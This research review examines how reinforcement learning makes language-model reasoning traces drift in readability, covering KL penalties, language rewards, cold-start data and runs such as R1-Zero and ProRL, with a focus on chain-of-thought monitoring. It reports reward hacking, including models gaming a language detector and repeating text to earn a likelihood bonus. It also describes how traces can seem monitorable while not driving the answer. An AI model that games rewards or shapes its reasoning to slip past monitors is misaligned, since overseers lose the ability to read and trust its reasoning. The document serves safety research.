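A model's earlier training appears to strongly affect how it changes under random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on identical responses with identical random rewards. One checkpoint's score rose from 13.5% to as much as 80.0%, while the other's ended no higher than 9.5%. These scores measure performance, not wording, so they are only indirect evidence about how reasoning traces drift.

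Older experiments show how far language can drift when training rewards only task success. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman trained an image-captioning model to communicate with another model. Without a KL penalty, the captioning model stopped producing grammatical sentences. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), one translation model passed text to another. Constraining the text to look like English reduced drift but did not preserve the text's meaning. These systems were far smaller than today's models and started with weaker language skills.

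*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that KL penalties and the need to write a final answer people can understand both restrain drift in reasoning models. The need for a clear answer is a weak restraint in mathematics, where the answer may be a single number. The paper also warns that a KL penalty may not prevent shifts in meaning if the words still look ordinary.

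Researchers disagree about whether drift happens by default. In the discussion under *The unintelligibility is ours*, one commenter argues that outcome training produces semantic drift unless developers act against it, and that clear traces are a reason to suspect they did. Another replies that this makes the claim hard to test, because unreadable traces support it and its defenders can always attribute readable ones to undisclosed training.

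Outcome rewards can teach a model useless habits because every token in a successful attempt gets the same credit. A model that happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning may learn the repetition along with the reasoning. Caleb Biddulph develops this idea in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, using a model that learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians. When the model wrote its usual trace, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When it had to answer immediately, it still followed it 73.6% or 81.3% of the time, depending on the prompt.

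Biddulph concludes that the model mostly did not need its trace, and attributes the lower scores to the unfamiliar format. But if guessing would score about 50%, removing the trace eliminated between a third and a half of the model's advantage over guessing. The traces were also readable, so the experiment supports the claim that training can preserve useless text, but not the claim that the text becomes illegible.

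Removing the strange passages and measuring accuracy should in principle distinguish this explanation from compression. 1a3orn expects accuracy to fall sharply if the passages carry reasoning, and little or not at all if they are accidental. Sullivan and Koller cite Jose's finding that accuracy fell considerably, which counts against the text being purely useless. But the result is hard to interpret, because removing the passages also leaves the model working from text unlike its training data.

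Meta's *CWM* (2025), the clearest report of accidental reinforcement in a large run, describes a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained without a KL penalty. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards, so it became rarer at the start of reinforcement learning. It could increase later, especially in long software engineering tasks, when some attempts containing gibberish succeeded and training reinforced them. Meta gives no curve or rates for this pattern.

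Meta stopped the increase by discarding any attempt that contained a rare token that the model had given a probability below roughly one in a million. This filter would not catch a common word that had gradually acquired a new meaning, because by then the model would be using the word with high probability.

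## What long open training runs show

Meta's remarks on gibberish in CWM are unusual because few developers describe how a model's wording changed during a run. The developers of the longest open runs logged accuracy at many points but published no readability curves. They also published scattered observations about the traces and enough settings to estimate how much training each model had.

The two longest open training runs are DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero and ProRL, NVIDIA's prolonged training of a small model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes the NVIDIA run. Two academic groups trained for less time but examined the traces more closely. Xiong and colleagues measured monitorability. Shen, Li and colleagues trained small models on chess puzzles and mathematics in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026).

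| | R1-Zero | ProRL | Monitorability runs | Mathematics runs (Shen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 and 4 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Steps | 10,400 | 3,000 | 800 | up to 3,000 |
| Questions × attempts per step | 32 × 16 | 256 × 16 | 128 × 16 | 128 × 8 |
| Sampled traces | 5.3 million | 12.3 million | 1.6 million | 3.1 million |
| Length limit in tokens | 32,768, later 65,536 | 8,192 | 4,096 | 3,584 |
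| Most tokens possible | 211 billion | 101 billion | 6.7 billion | 11 billion |

The token figures are upper bounds that assume every trace reached the length limit, so the actual counts are lower. The ProRL column combines the step count and length limit from *BroRL* with the usual batch settings from *Scaling Up RL*. It is approximate because NVIDIA changed some settings during training.

R1-Zero trained for more than three times as many steps as ProRL but on fewer than half as many traces. Each ProRL step updates the model four times, for a total of about 12,000 updates, slightly more than R1-Zero had. *Scaling Up RL* mentions stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps". If that refers to a run of this size, "steps" must mean some other unit.

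### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, without first fine-tuning it on example reasoning traces. The run took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs and went through the training questions 1.6 times. *DeepSeek-R1* lists poor readability and language mixing among the model's faults, and attributes the mixing to a base model trained mostly on Chinese and English text. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's report describing R1-Zero's content as "often not suitable for reading".

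Those statements describe the model at the end of the run. The later, fuller version of the paper includes several training curves, but none of them shows readability. The traces may have been hard to read from the start, worsened gradually or worsened only late in the run. DeepSeek also doesn't report what share of the traces were unreadable. Some were good enough for DeepSeek to filter, rewrite and use as starting data for its next model.

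DeepSeek also prints an excerpt from an intermediate checkpoint, in which the model works on an equation with nested square roots. The excerpt is easy to follow, even where the model interrupts itself with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek chose it to illustrate the model rethinking its work, so it isn't a fair sample, but it shows that the model could write clear English partway through the run.

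Of the published training curves, word counts come closest to describing the writing. Three experts listed ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify". By the end of training, DeepSeek's model used these words five to seven times as often as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Longer traces may explain part of the increase, especially since DeepSeek doubled the length limit at step 8,200.

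Even so, the late arrival of "wait" suggests that a habit of wording can appear after thousands of steps with little sign of it, so a short study could miss it. R1-Zero had produced about 2 million traces by step 4,000, more than Xiong and colleagues sampled in an 800-step run. The comparison is loose because their models had learned to write long traces before the experiment began.

*DeepSeek-R1* includes one curve of a readability measure over training, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces, then ran reinforcement learning and tracked the share of words in the intended language. Without a reward for language consistency, that share fell gradually as training continued. This is direct evidence of a gradual decline within a run, but on the narrowest measure of readability and in a model about a hundredth the size of R1-Zero.

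### NVIDIA's prolonged training

With ProRL, NVIDIA tested whether a small model would keep improving if reinforcement learning continued well past the usual stopping point. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could already write coherent reasoning traces. NVIDIA trained it with a small KL penalty on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours over eight consecutive runs.

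NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* plots validation scores, KL distance, response length and entropy, which measures how varied the model's next-word choices are. It doesn't plot any measure of readability. Response length has the clearest connection to the traces, but the way it changed during training shows why it can't be used to measure their readability.

In the first run, responses became shorter as the model adapted to a limit of about 8,000 tokens, then grew longer as scores improved. In the second, scores kept rising while length stayed roughly the same. NVIDIA added instruction-following tasks for the third run and continued until length jumped, mainly because the model was repeating its answers and failing to stop. A penalty for responses that didn't end properly then reduced length modestly. Length rose again, along with scores, when NVIDIA increased the number of attempts per question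 from 16 to 32. Longer responses could therefore reflect either useful extra work or repetition.

These interventions also complicate any comparison between the first and last models. Any difference in readability could come from the number of training steps, the added tasks, the penalty or the longer limit of 16,000 tokens that NVIDIA used in the final run.

*BroRL* continued training from a ProRL model. Mathematics performance had plateaued and then declined with further training under the old recipe, but it improved again when the researchers sampled far more attempts per question. Both results are task scores, which can fall or recover without any change in how easy the model's traces are to follow.

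### Monitorability and the training data

Xiong and colleagues come closer to what a readability study would need because they measured the same property at many checkpoints. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B on different kinds of data and tested them mainly with misleading hints. Their score multiplies the share of hint-influenced answers that a monitor flags by the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag, with some adjustments.

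The results below are averages for the two models on science, code and general-knowledge questions.

| Training data | Best gain by step 300 | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Instruction following only | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Code only | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics only | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | +0.06 | 0.00 |

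Every row has the same number of steps, so the differences come from the data or from chance. Only mathematics declined after step 300, while the full mixture kept producing gains. The early figures probably overstate the improvement, because each is the best result from several checkpoints. Even if scores only fluctuated around a constant level, the best would be above the starting score.

A plateau can also be temporary. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on everything except instruction following for 600 steps, then on instruction following alone for another 600. Qwen3-4B reached a peak score of 0.639, compared with 0.542 without the second stage. The smaller model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420. The two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, but most of the single-source runs gained little after step 300, so the change of data is a more likely explanation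 for the gains than the extra steps.

Monitorability also varied with the length limit and the difficulty of the training questions. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same mathematics questions, raising the length limit during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29, although accuracy improved slightly. Training for 400 steps on hard questions gave an average of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones. The researchers suggest that the model seldom solved the hard questions and so had little reward to learn from.

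This matters for much longer runs because developers often change these settings during training. DeepSeek and NVIDIA both raised their length limits late in their runs. NVIDIA also discarded questions that the model always got right, which shifts training towards harder questions as the model improves. If the effects that Xiong and colleagues found hold in larger models, such changes could reduce monitorability during a long run, even if the additional steps alone would not.

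It is uncertain how far these results apply to readability, because the monitor was instructed to look for an explicit mention of the hint. The researchers also found that scores tended to be higher when the model attended more to the prompt, and lower when its answer attended more to the trace. They warn that this could make a model seem more monitorable than it is, because the trace could mention the right things but have little influence on the answer. Scores might therefore improve because traces refer to the prompt more often, even if the reasoning is no easier to follow.

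### Better reasoning in less orderly traces

Shen and colleagues used chess because an engine can judge each move in a trace, whereas judging each sentence of a mathematical argument is much harder. They first trained models on human games, then fine-tuned them on traces that listed possible continuations of a position. Finally, they trained the models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if the model found every move in a puzzle's solution and 0 otherwise. The traces contain only chess moves, written with a vocabulary of 81 tokens.

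The researchers followed a 50-million-parameter model's choice of moves up to step 750 of reinforcement learning. They also examined how the traces of this model and a 20-million-parameter model changed. The traces improved although the reward didn't score them. The models considered stronger moves, predicted the opponent's replies better, and more often included the correct move among their candidates. They considered more alternatives but did not look further ahead.

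The traces also became less orderly. Fine-tuning had taught the models to finish one line of play before starting the next, but during reinforcement learning they followed this order less strictly and returned more often to lines they had already considered. A person reading from top to bottom might find the later traces harder to follow, even though the chess in them was better and a program could still reconstruct the tree of moves.

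The result is a reason not to treat better reasoning as evidence of better readability. It can't show whether English prose would change in the same way, because a chess trace has no grammar to lose and the rules of the game fix each token's meaning. The moves improved, which suggests that the models kept using the tokens with those meanings.

Shen and colleagues also trained 1.5-billion-parameter language models on mathematics for up to 3,000 steps without a KL penalty. The models started from 14 checkpoints of a single pretraining run and wrote ordinary mathematical text. The researchers report only accuracy for this experiment, but it would suit a readability study. The models shared an architecture and training recipe but differed in how much pretraining they had, so a difference in how their traces changed would be easier to explain than in ProRL.

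### Collapse and drift

Readability can fall gradually as language drift builds up over many updates, sometimes while the model becomes more accurate. A sudden fall may instead mean that training has collapsed, in which case rewards also fall and the output may degenerate into repetition or gibberish.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, found that the starting checkpoint can determine whether training collapses. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on traces that combined reasoning with calls to a Python tool, then began reinforcement learning from copies saved after 1, 8 and 16 passes through the data. Training collapsed when it started from the 1-pass and 16-pass copies, but not from the 8-pass copy.

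After one pass, the model called the tool often but had not learned to use it well, and the researchers think reinforcement learning amplified its mistakes. The checkpoint after 16 passes also failed, even though it was more accurate than the one after 8. The researchers traced this failure to a mismatch between the software that generates text and the software that updates the model, which can assign different probabilities to the same tokens. The mismatch was about five times as large after 16 passes as after 8. A developer could check for it before starting a long run, whereas choosing by accuracy alone would have meant picking the wrong checkpoint.

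Changing the update schedule also stabilized training, which collapsed when the researchers made four updates from each batch of samples but not when they sampled afresh for every update. Repeated updates alone aren't enough to cause collapse, though, since DeepSeek made 16 per batch and NVIDIA made four, and both companies' models improved over thousands of steps. Cheng and colleagues argue that tool use makes training more fragile because the model must continue from the tool's output, which it didn't write.

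The collapses are shown as training curves, without traces from the collapsed models, so it isn't clear whether the text became gibberish. The printed examples of failures come from before reinforcement learning. In one, a model without access to the tool wrote near-identical lines of code, with invented results, more than 1,500 times until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens. In another, a model repeated the same cycle of imports and errors for more than 80 consecutive tool calls.

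Almost any single line from these traces would be readable, so a judge that saw only a short passage could give it a high score, even though someone reading the whole trace would learn nothing after the first few lines. A readability study should therefore report repetition and unfinished traces separately from strange wording. A separate measure of repetition would clearly detect the problem in the third ProRL run, in which the model kept repeating its answers.

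The gibberish in Meta's CWM doesn't fit neatly into one category. It was as unreadable as the output of a model whose training has collapsed, but it spread because ordinary rewards reinforced it while training was still working as designed.

Averaging across runs can make sudden collapses in readability look gradual. Suppose ten runs each produce 98% readable traces until they collapse at different steps, after which they produce no readable ones. The average falls by almost ten points with each collapse, and with enough runs it would look like a steady decline. Plotting each run separately would make the sudden collapses obvious, as would plotting reward beside readability.

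### Released models that could still be tested

Outsiders could recover some of the missing evidence by giving the same questions to released models from different points in training. But the runs above have fewer released models than their length might suggest.

- **DeepSeek-R1-Zero.** DeepSeek has released its R1 models, and the base model from which R1-Zero started is also open. Testers can compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, but the 10,400 steps in between remain a gap. The base model may also need examples in its prompt before it writes comparable traces, which would influence their style.
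- **ProRL.** The starting model is open, and NVIDIA has released Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B as well as the 3,000-step checkpoint that *BroRL* used. These could provide three points for comparison. A tester would first need to establish whether the two NVIDIA models come from the same continuous run, since otherwise a line between them wouldn't describe either one's training.
- **The chess and mathematics experiments.** Shen and colleagues link to a collection of models and data for the chess work, along with their code. The mathematics checkpoints would be more useful for studying readability, so the first thing to check is whether the collection includes them, and whether it has copies from during reinforcement learning as well as from before it.
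- **The tool-use models.** When their paper appeared in May 2026, Cheng and colleagues said that their models and dataset were coming soon. Copies from the collapsed runs would be the most valuable part, because they would show what the text looked like as training failed.

Repeating a small training run may be more informative than testing these scattered models. Xiong and colleagues used open starting models, public training software and a few thousand questions of each kind. Saving a copy every 50 steps of one 800-step run would give 17 checkpoints from the same recipe, including the starting model. Detecting a rise in unreadable traces from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 traces per checkpoint under ideal conditions, or about 39,000 in total, which is less than 3% of the number sampled during the training run.

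## What happens when the KL penalty is removed

Removing the KL penalty would plausibly make a model's writing stranger, because in the basic recipe the penalty is the only part of the objective that depends on a trace's wording. Several groups have compared training with and without the penalty, but they measured benchmark scores, response length or entropy, not readability. DeepSeek and NVIDIA kept a KL penalty in their long runs, while Meta trained CWM without one.

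### The price of leaving the reference

With the penalty, training maximizes

average reward − β × KL distance from the reference model

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, and the coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from it. For a single trace, the distance in nats is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of writing it to the reference model's. The KL distance is the average of this value over the traces the trained model writes.

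The KL penalty for a trace 40 nats from the reference is 0.04 at a coefficient of 0.001 and 0.4 at 0.01. A correct answer receives a reward of 1, so at the lower coefficient a model gains far more by being right than it loses by writing oddly. A little odd text is enough to reach 40 nats. If the reference model assigns a word a probability of one in a million and the trained model assigns it one in two, that word alone adds 13 nats. As *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) explains, this form of KL becomes very large when the trained model assigns high probability to something that has almost none under the reference.

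The KL penalty is much smaller when a model narrows the range of phrases it uses. If it always uses a phrase that the reference model used half the time, the penalty is only 0.7 nats. Sullivan and Koller measure drift in the opposite direction, where drift can be infinite if the model stops using an alternative. Their theorem that capping drift also caps reward therefore does not directly apply to this penalty.

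*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reference model's influence never fades, however long training lasts. The ideal model under the penalty is a reweighted version of the reference:

ideal probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

With the KL penalty, if plain English and private shorthand earn the same reward, the ideal model uses them in the same proportion as the reference model does, because only a difference in reward would change that proportion. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct traces is equally good.

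At small coefficients, however, the penalty has little effect on the choice between writing styles unless they are almost equally accurate. Suppose the reference model writes shorthand in one trace per million and English in the rest. Suppose also that shorthand leads to the right answer 92% of the time and English 90%, and that training doesn't change these rates. At a coefficient of 0.01, the model that maximizes reward minus the penalty writes shorthand in about seven traces per million. At 0.001, the same two-point advantage multiplies the odds of shorthand by nearly 500 million, and almost every trace is in shorthand.

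*DAPO* (2025), which describes ByteDance's training system, writes the GRPO objective with the KL term averaged over each trace's tokens. In a trace of 4,000 tokens, a total of 40 nats becomes 0.01 nats per token, and at a coefficient of 0.001 the penalty falls from 0.04 to 0.00001. The reward part of the update is also divided by length, so the balance between the two at any single token stays the same, but the penalty no longer reflects the trace's total distance from the reference model. PPO, an older algorithm, usually subtracts the penalty from the reward token by token, so the same trace would receive 0.96 instead of 1. GRPO leaves the reward at 1 and pushes each token's probability towards the reference model's.

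*DeepSeek-R1* notes that PPO's way of applying the KL penalty may discourage long responses, because the penalty accumulates with every token. The same KL coefficient can therefore have different effects in different training setups.

### What the penalty preserves

The KL penalty keeps a model's traces close to those of the reference model it was trained from, so they stay readable only if the reference model's traces were readable. If a tenth of the reference model's correct traces mix English and Chinese, a perfectly effective penalty would keep that share at a tenth.

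Text that is likely under the reference model can still be bad. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026), researchers gave a model a bonus for successful responses that had a high probability under the reference. The average log-probability per token rose from −1.50 to −0.68, but a score for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The model had learned to repeat itself, since repetition is easy to predict. Its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct token pairs fell from 0.713 to 0.177. A KL penalty is less vulnerable to this because it also penalizes the model for concentrating on a few outputs. The experiment scored responses rather than reasoning traces, but it is a good reason not to treat closeness to the reference as a measure of readability.

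A higher KL coefficient coincided with worse text in *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025), which compares coefficients of 0.04 and 0.001. At 0.04, the model wrote long, often nonsensical responses for about 200 steps before response length returned to normal. Training at 0.001 was stable and gave slightly better results on three of four tests. The researchers noticed the nonsense but did not score it. The comparison also appears to rest on one run at each setting, so the coefficient may not have been the cause.

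### Why many recipes drop it

Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open reproduction of R1-Zero's training, omits the KL penalty. So do DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Magistral, Mistral's first reasoning model. DeepSeek and NVIDIA kept the penalty but replaced the reference model during training.

| Recipe | Coefficient | Comparison with and without the penalty | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 0 | None found | – |
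| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 0 | Two forms of penalty against none | Benchmark scores, response length |
| Dr. GRPO | 0 | None found | – |
| Magistral | 0 | None found | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps | None found | – |
| NVIDIA's prolonged run | 0.0001, reference replaced when progress stalled | 0 against 0.0001 | Entropy |

ByteDance dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long reasoning traces can move far from its starting point, which makes the restriction unnecessary. Mistral gives a similar reason in *Magistral* (2025), adding that the model diverges substantially under GRPO even with the penalty and that keeping a copy of the reference model isn't worth the computation. If so, removing the penalty may make little difference to the wording of the traces, but that would be because the penalty was already too weak to protect it.

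Liu and colleagues, who developed Dr. GRPO, argue that the KL penalty is unnecessary when a program checks final answers. In training on human preferences, a learned reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and the penalty keeps the trained model writing similar text. A program that checks answers doesn't have this limit. The argument is sound about the accuracy of the reward, but removing the penalty leaves the trace's readability unprotected, because the program would still mark a correct answer as correct after a page of gibberish.

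Liu and colleagues cite *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that training works better without the penalty. Hu, Zhang and colleagues trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL term in the loss, with a KL penalty on the reward, and with neither. The version with neither had the best average score on three benchmarks and the best growth in response length. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give the scores or the coefficients in the text. Another test, on a Llama model, also favoured training without a KL term.

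In their main run, which had no KL penalty, Hu and colleagues counted responses containing words such as "wait" and "recheck". They also read outputs from before and after step 680, when reward and response length began rising faster. They report more pronounced reflection in the later outputs but don't discuss whether the prose became harder to follow.

In *DAPO*, ByteDance's researchers observed that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words. They blamed GRPO's division of each sample's loss by its length, which gives each token in a long, bad sample little weight, so they weighted all tokens equally. This raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, only from 41 to 42, but they found that it made training more stable.

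*DAPO*'s full set of changes raised the AIME score from 30 to 50, but its results don't isolate the effect of removing the KL penalty. *DAPO* also doesn't report how much gibberish appeared, so nobody can tell whether a penalty would have reduced it.

### Moving the reference

NVIDIA defends the penalty in *Scaling Up RL*. Its researchers think the case for removing it applies mainly to base models, whereas they started from a model that already wrote coherent traces. Results from Skywork-OR1, another open recipe, support removing it. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its developers also started from a distilled DeepSeek model, and found that the penalty pulled the model back towards the reference until its AIME score stopped improving.

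Some labs keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference model. NVIDIA found that the KL term could dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so at intervals it made the current model the new reference and reset the optimizer's state. When NVIDIA continued its first run without a reset, scores on a coding benchmark dropped sharply. DeepSeek replaced R1-Zero's reference on a fixed schedule to balance stability against room to explore.

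*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses a moving reference, because its reward favours short reasoning and a model that changes too fast can forget how to reason. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), resetting the reference also worked better than a KL coefficient that was fixed or shrank over time, though the experiments used a learned reward model.

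Resetting the reference model makes the KL penalty limit how fast readability can change, but not how far it can drift overall. A shorthand habit that began in one trace in a million and doubled in frequency every 400 steps would reach about half of all traces after 19 such periods, and R1-Zero's training lasted 26. With a reset each period, the shorthand would never put a trace more than 0.7 nats from the current reference, which would reduce reward by 0.0007 at DeepSeek's coefficient. With a fixed reference, the distance would reach 13 nats by the end, but even that would reduce reward by only 0.013.

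### Whether removal makes text less natural

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no ablation that scores the wording of reasoning traces at several KL coefficients. The nearest comparisons measure entropy and response length. In NVIDIA's comparison, entropy fell sharply without a penalty and held up better at a coefficient of 0.0001. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares coefficients of 0 and 0.005 and finds that the penalty moderately slowed a collapse in response length, but its rewards came from the model's own confidence rather than a checker.

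*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that, after enough training, research plans scored better without the KL penalty. On some criteria, including how detailed and specific the solution was, scores declined with further training only when the penalty was on. These grades apply to the finished plans, not the reasoning traces, and a good plan can follow an unreadable trace.

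Comparing whole training recipes also doesn't show how removing the KL penalty affects readability, because the systems differ in their starting models, data and rewards, any of which could matter more than the penalty. CWM produced gibberish without a penalty, and the older image-captioning model lost its grammar without one. But R1-Zero's traces were hard to read even with a penalty, and NVIDIA's model became repetitive with one. Mistral frequently saw English, Chinese and Russian mixed together in early experiments without language constraints, but describes those outputs as coherent.

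DAPO and Magistral dropped the KL penalty and also loosened clipping, which limits how much one update can change the model. They raised the upper limit so that the probabilities of rare tokens could rise more in each round. Under the usual limit of 20%, a token with a 1% chance can rise to 1.2% in one round, and under DAPO's limit it can rise to 1.28%. If every round used the full allowance, the token would reach 50% after 22 rounds under the usual limit and after 16 under DAPO's. *Reward Budgeting* adds that clipping does not guarantee any bound on how far the model moves in total. If a model writes strangely after both changes, either might be the cause.

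Removing a strong KL penalty with a fixed, readable reference model could therefore plausibly make the text less natural. There is much less reason to expect this with the penalties that DeepSeek and NVIDIA used, which were small and had moving reference models. Removing one of those may change the wording very little.

A direct test would train the same model with a fixed reference at KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.04, and again at 0.001 with the reference reset every 400 steps. Everything else would stay the same, including the clipping limits and the form of the KL term, and no run would use a language reward. The tasks should be ones the model rarely solves at first, since Sullivan and Koller's results suggest that easy tasks produce little drift. Three seeds per setting would make 15 runs, each long enough for several resets.

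The researchers would measure the share of unreadable traces at every checkpoint, using the same judge and questions. They would need to compare runs at equal accuracy as well as at equal numbers of sampled tokens, because a model trained with a strong KL penalty might stay readable only because it learned less.

The researchers could test what the penalty preserves by repeating the 15 runs on a version of the same model fine-tuned so that a tenth of its traces mix languages or use shorthand. If the penalty simply keeps a model's writing close to how it started, the strongest coefficient should give the most readable traces when training starts from the original model, but should preserve the language mixing and shorthand in the fine-tuned one.

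## Starting data, language rewards and later repair

A KL penalty can at best preserve the style a model starts with, so a developer who wants readable traces has to teach that style first. Developers usually do this by fine-tuning the model on readable worked traces, called cold-start data, before reinforcement learning begins. They can then reward the model for staying in one language during reinforcement learning, and try to repair its traces afterwards.

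### Readable traces before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek made R1's cold-start data from the traces of R1-Zero, which were often hard to read. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers collected thousands of reasoning questions, had R1-Zero answer each one several times, and kept correct answers in a readable format. They filtered out repetition and mixed languages. Annotators rewrote some traces in a conversational style, and a language model used those as examples to rewrite more, translating them into the question's language where necessary. People checked the results, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on them for two or three passes.

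DeepSeek's motive was mainly commercial, since it thought users would prefer a trace that reads like someone thinking aloud. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than is warranted, since the style was designed by its engineers.

DeepSeek published benchmark scores for each stage of R1's training, but no readability scores.

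| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold-start data | After first reinforcement learning | After second fine-tuning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

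The model trained with cold-start data alone was much worse at mathematics than R1-Zero, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset. Later training raised its AIME score above R1-Zero's, but its CNMO and GPQA scores remained lower. These remaining gaps don't isolate the effect of making the reasoning readable, because the later stages also added general-purpose data and rewards for helpfulness and safety.

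### A reward for staying in one language

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

Suppose the question is in English and the trace is "Fifteen pens make five packs. 每包四美元, so the total is $20." The Chinese means "each pack costs four dollars". Excluding "$20", the trace has nine English words and four Chinese ones, so it scores 9 ÷ 13, or 0.69. But Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that split the text only at spaces would count the Chinese as one word and give a score of 0.90. Two laboratories using the same formula could therefore report different scores for the same trace.

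DeepSeek adds this share directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and the format reward is ignored, the mixed trace earns 1.69 and a correct trace entirely in English earns 2. A wrong answer reasoned entirely in English earns 1, the same as a correct answer reasoned entirely in Chinese.

GRPO can turn even a small difference in this share into a strong incentive, because it divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If four attempts are all correct and only the fourth contains Chinese, the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, even if only one word in a hundred of the fourth is Chinese. When two of the four answers are wrong, the spread is far larger, and one Chinese word in a hundred lowers a correct attempt's advantage by only about 0.01.

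DeepSeek tested the language reward on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose language share fell gradually without it. With the reward, the share stayed stable throughout the run. The model's scores were comparable to those without the reward on a mathematics benchmark and slightly lower on a coding benchmark. The model had learned from readable traces before the test began, so the fall in its language share without the reward also shows that good starting data alone does not keep a model in one language.

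A language reward can reduce accuracy more when the model knows the target language less well. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO on school mathematics in Ukrainian. Without a language reward, the share of Ukrainian in its traces dropped to almost zero while accuracy rose sharply. Adding the reward kept the share high, but accuracy improved noticeably less. *Think Natively* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for M-Thinker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model meant to reason in the language of the question. When the researchers removed its language reward, accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English.

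The decline was gradual in DeepSeek's experiment, whereas the models in *Cross-lingual Collapse* typically used slightly more of the target language at first and then switched abruptly to English. An English speaker would presumably have found the traces easier to read after the switch, so the target language's share can fall while the text becomes clearer to some readers, even if others can no longer read it.

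Mixing languages does not always help accuracy. *Logic-RL* (2025) found significantly lower reasoning performance in its experiments when models mixed languages. The mixing may have disrupted the models' reasoning, or the models may have mixed languages more often on problems they were already failing to solve.

Mistral's version of the reward is smaller and coarser. In *Magistral*, a response earns 0.1 for the right format and 0.9 for the right answer. A program strips out formulas and code, and a classifier identifies the language of the question, the trace and the answer. If all three match, the response earns another 0.1, so a correct answer is always worth more than matching languages. Mistral also translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages. It reports that the model then followed the user's language with minimal mixing and no loss of performance on reasoning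 tasks. It also reports that the model could write traces in languages outside those six.

### What a language reward misses

Mistral's classifier gives each trace a single label, so the pen trace might pass as English and earn the full bonus despite its Chinese clause. Models can learn to exploit this. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examined M-Thinker, which was trained with an all-or-nothing language reward and another from a stronger model that judged its reasoning. M-Thinker often wrote poor reasoning full of Chinese and English words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. DeepSeek's formula would have given such traces a lower score because it counts words.

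Neither version of the language reward stops the model from dropping grammar or giving words private meanings. DeepSeek's formula gives full marks to "Fifteen pens, five packs, four each, twenty" and to any English word, whatever the model uses it to mean. Mistral's instructions even encourage note-like writing by telling the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" in its draft.

A language reward trains the model directly on the share of its trace written in the target language, so that share becomes a less useful warning of declining readability. Developers would need to score grammar and meaning separately to find out whether the writing had worsened in other ways.

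### Whether the effect lasts

R1's training is the best available test of cold-start data and a language reward together, and its reasoning traces did not stay fully readable. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek found the output sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". It filtered out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks, and collected about 600,000 reasoning examples for a second round of fine-tuning. Language mixing was again common in the second stage of reinforcement learning, especially when the training questions came in several languages.

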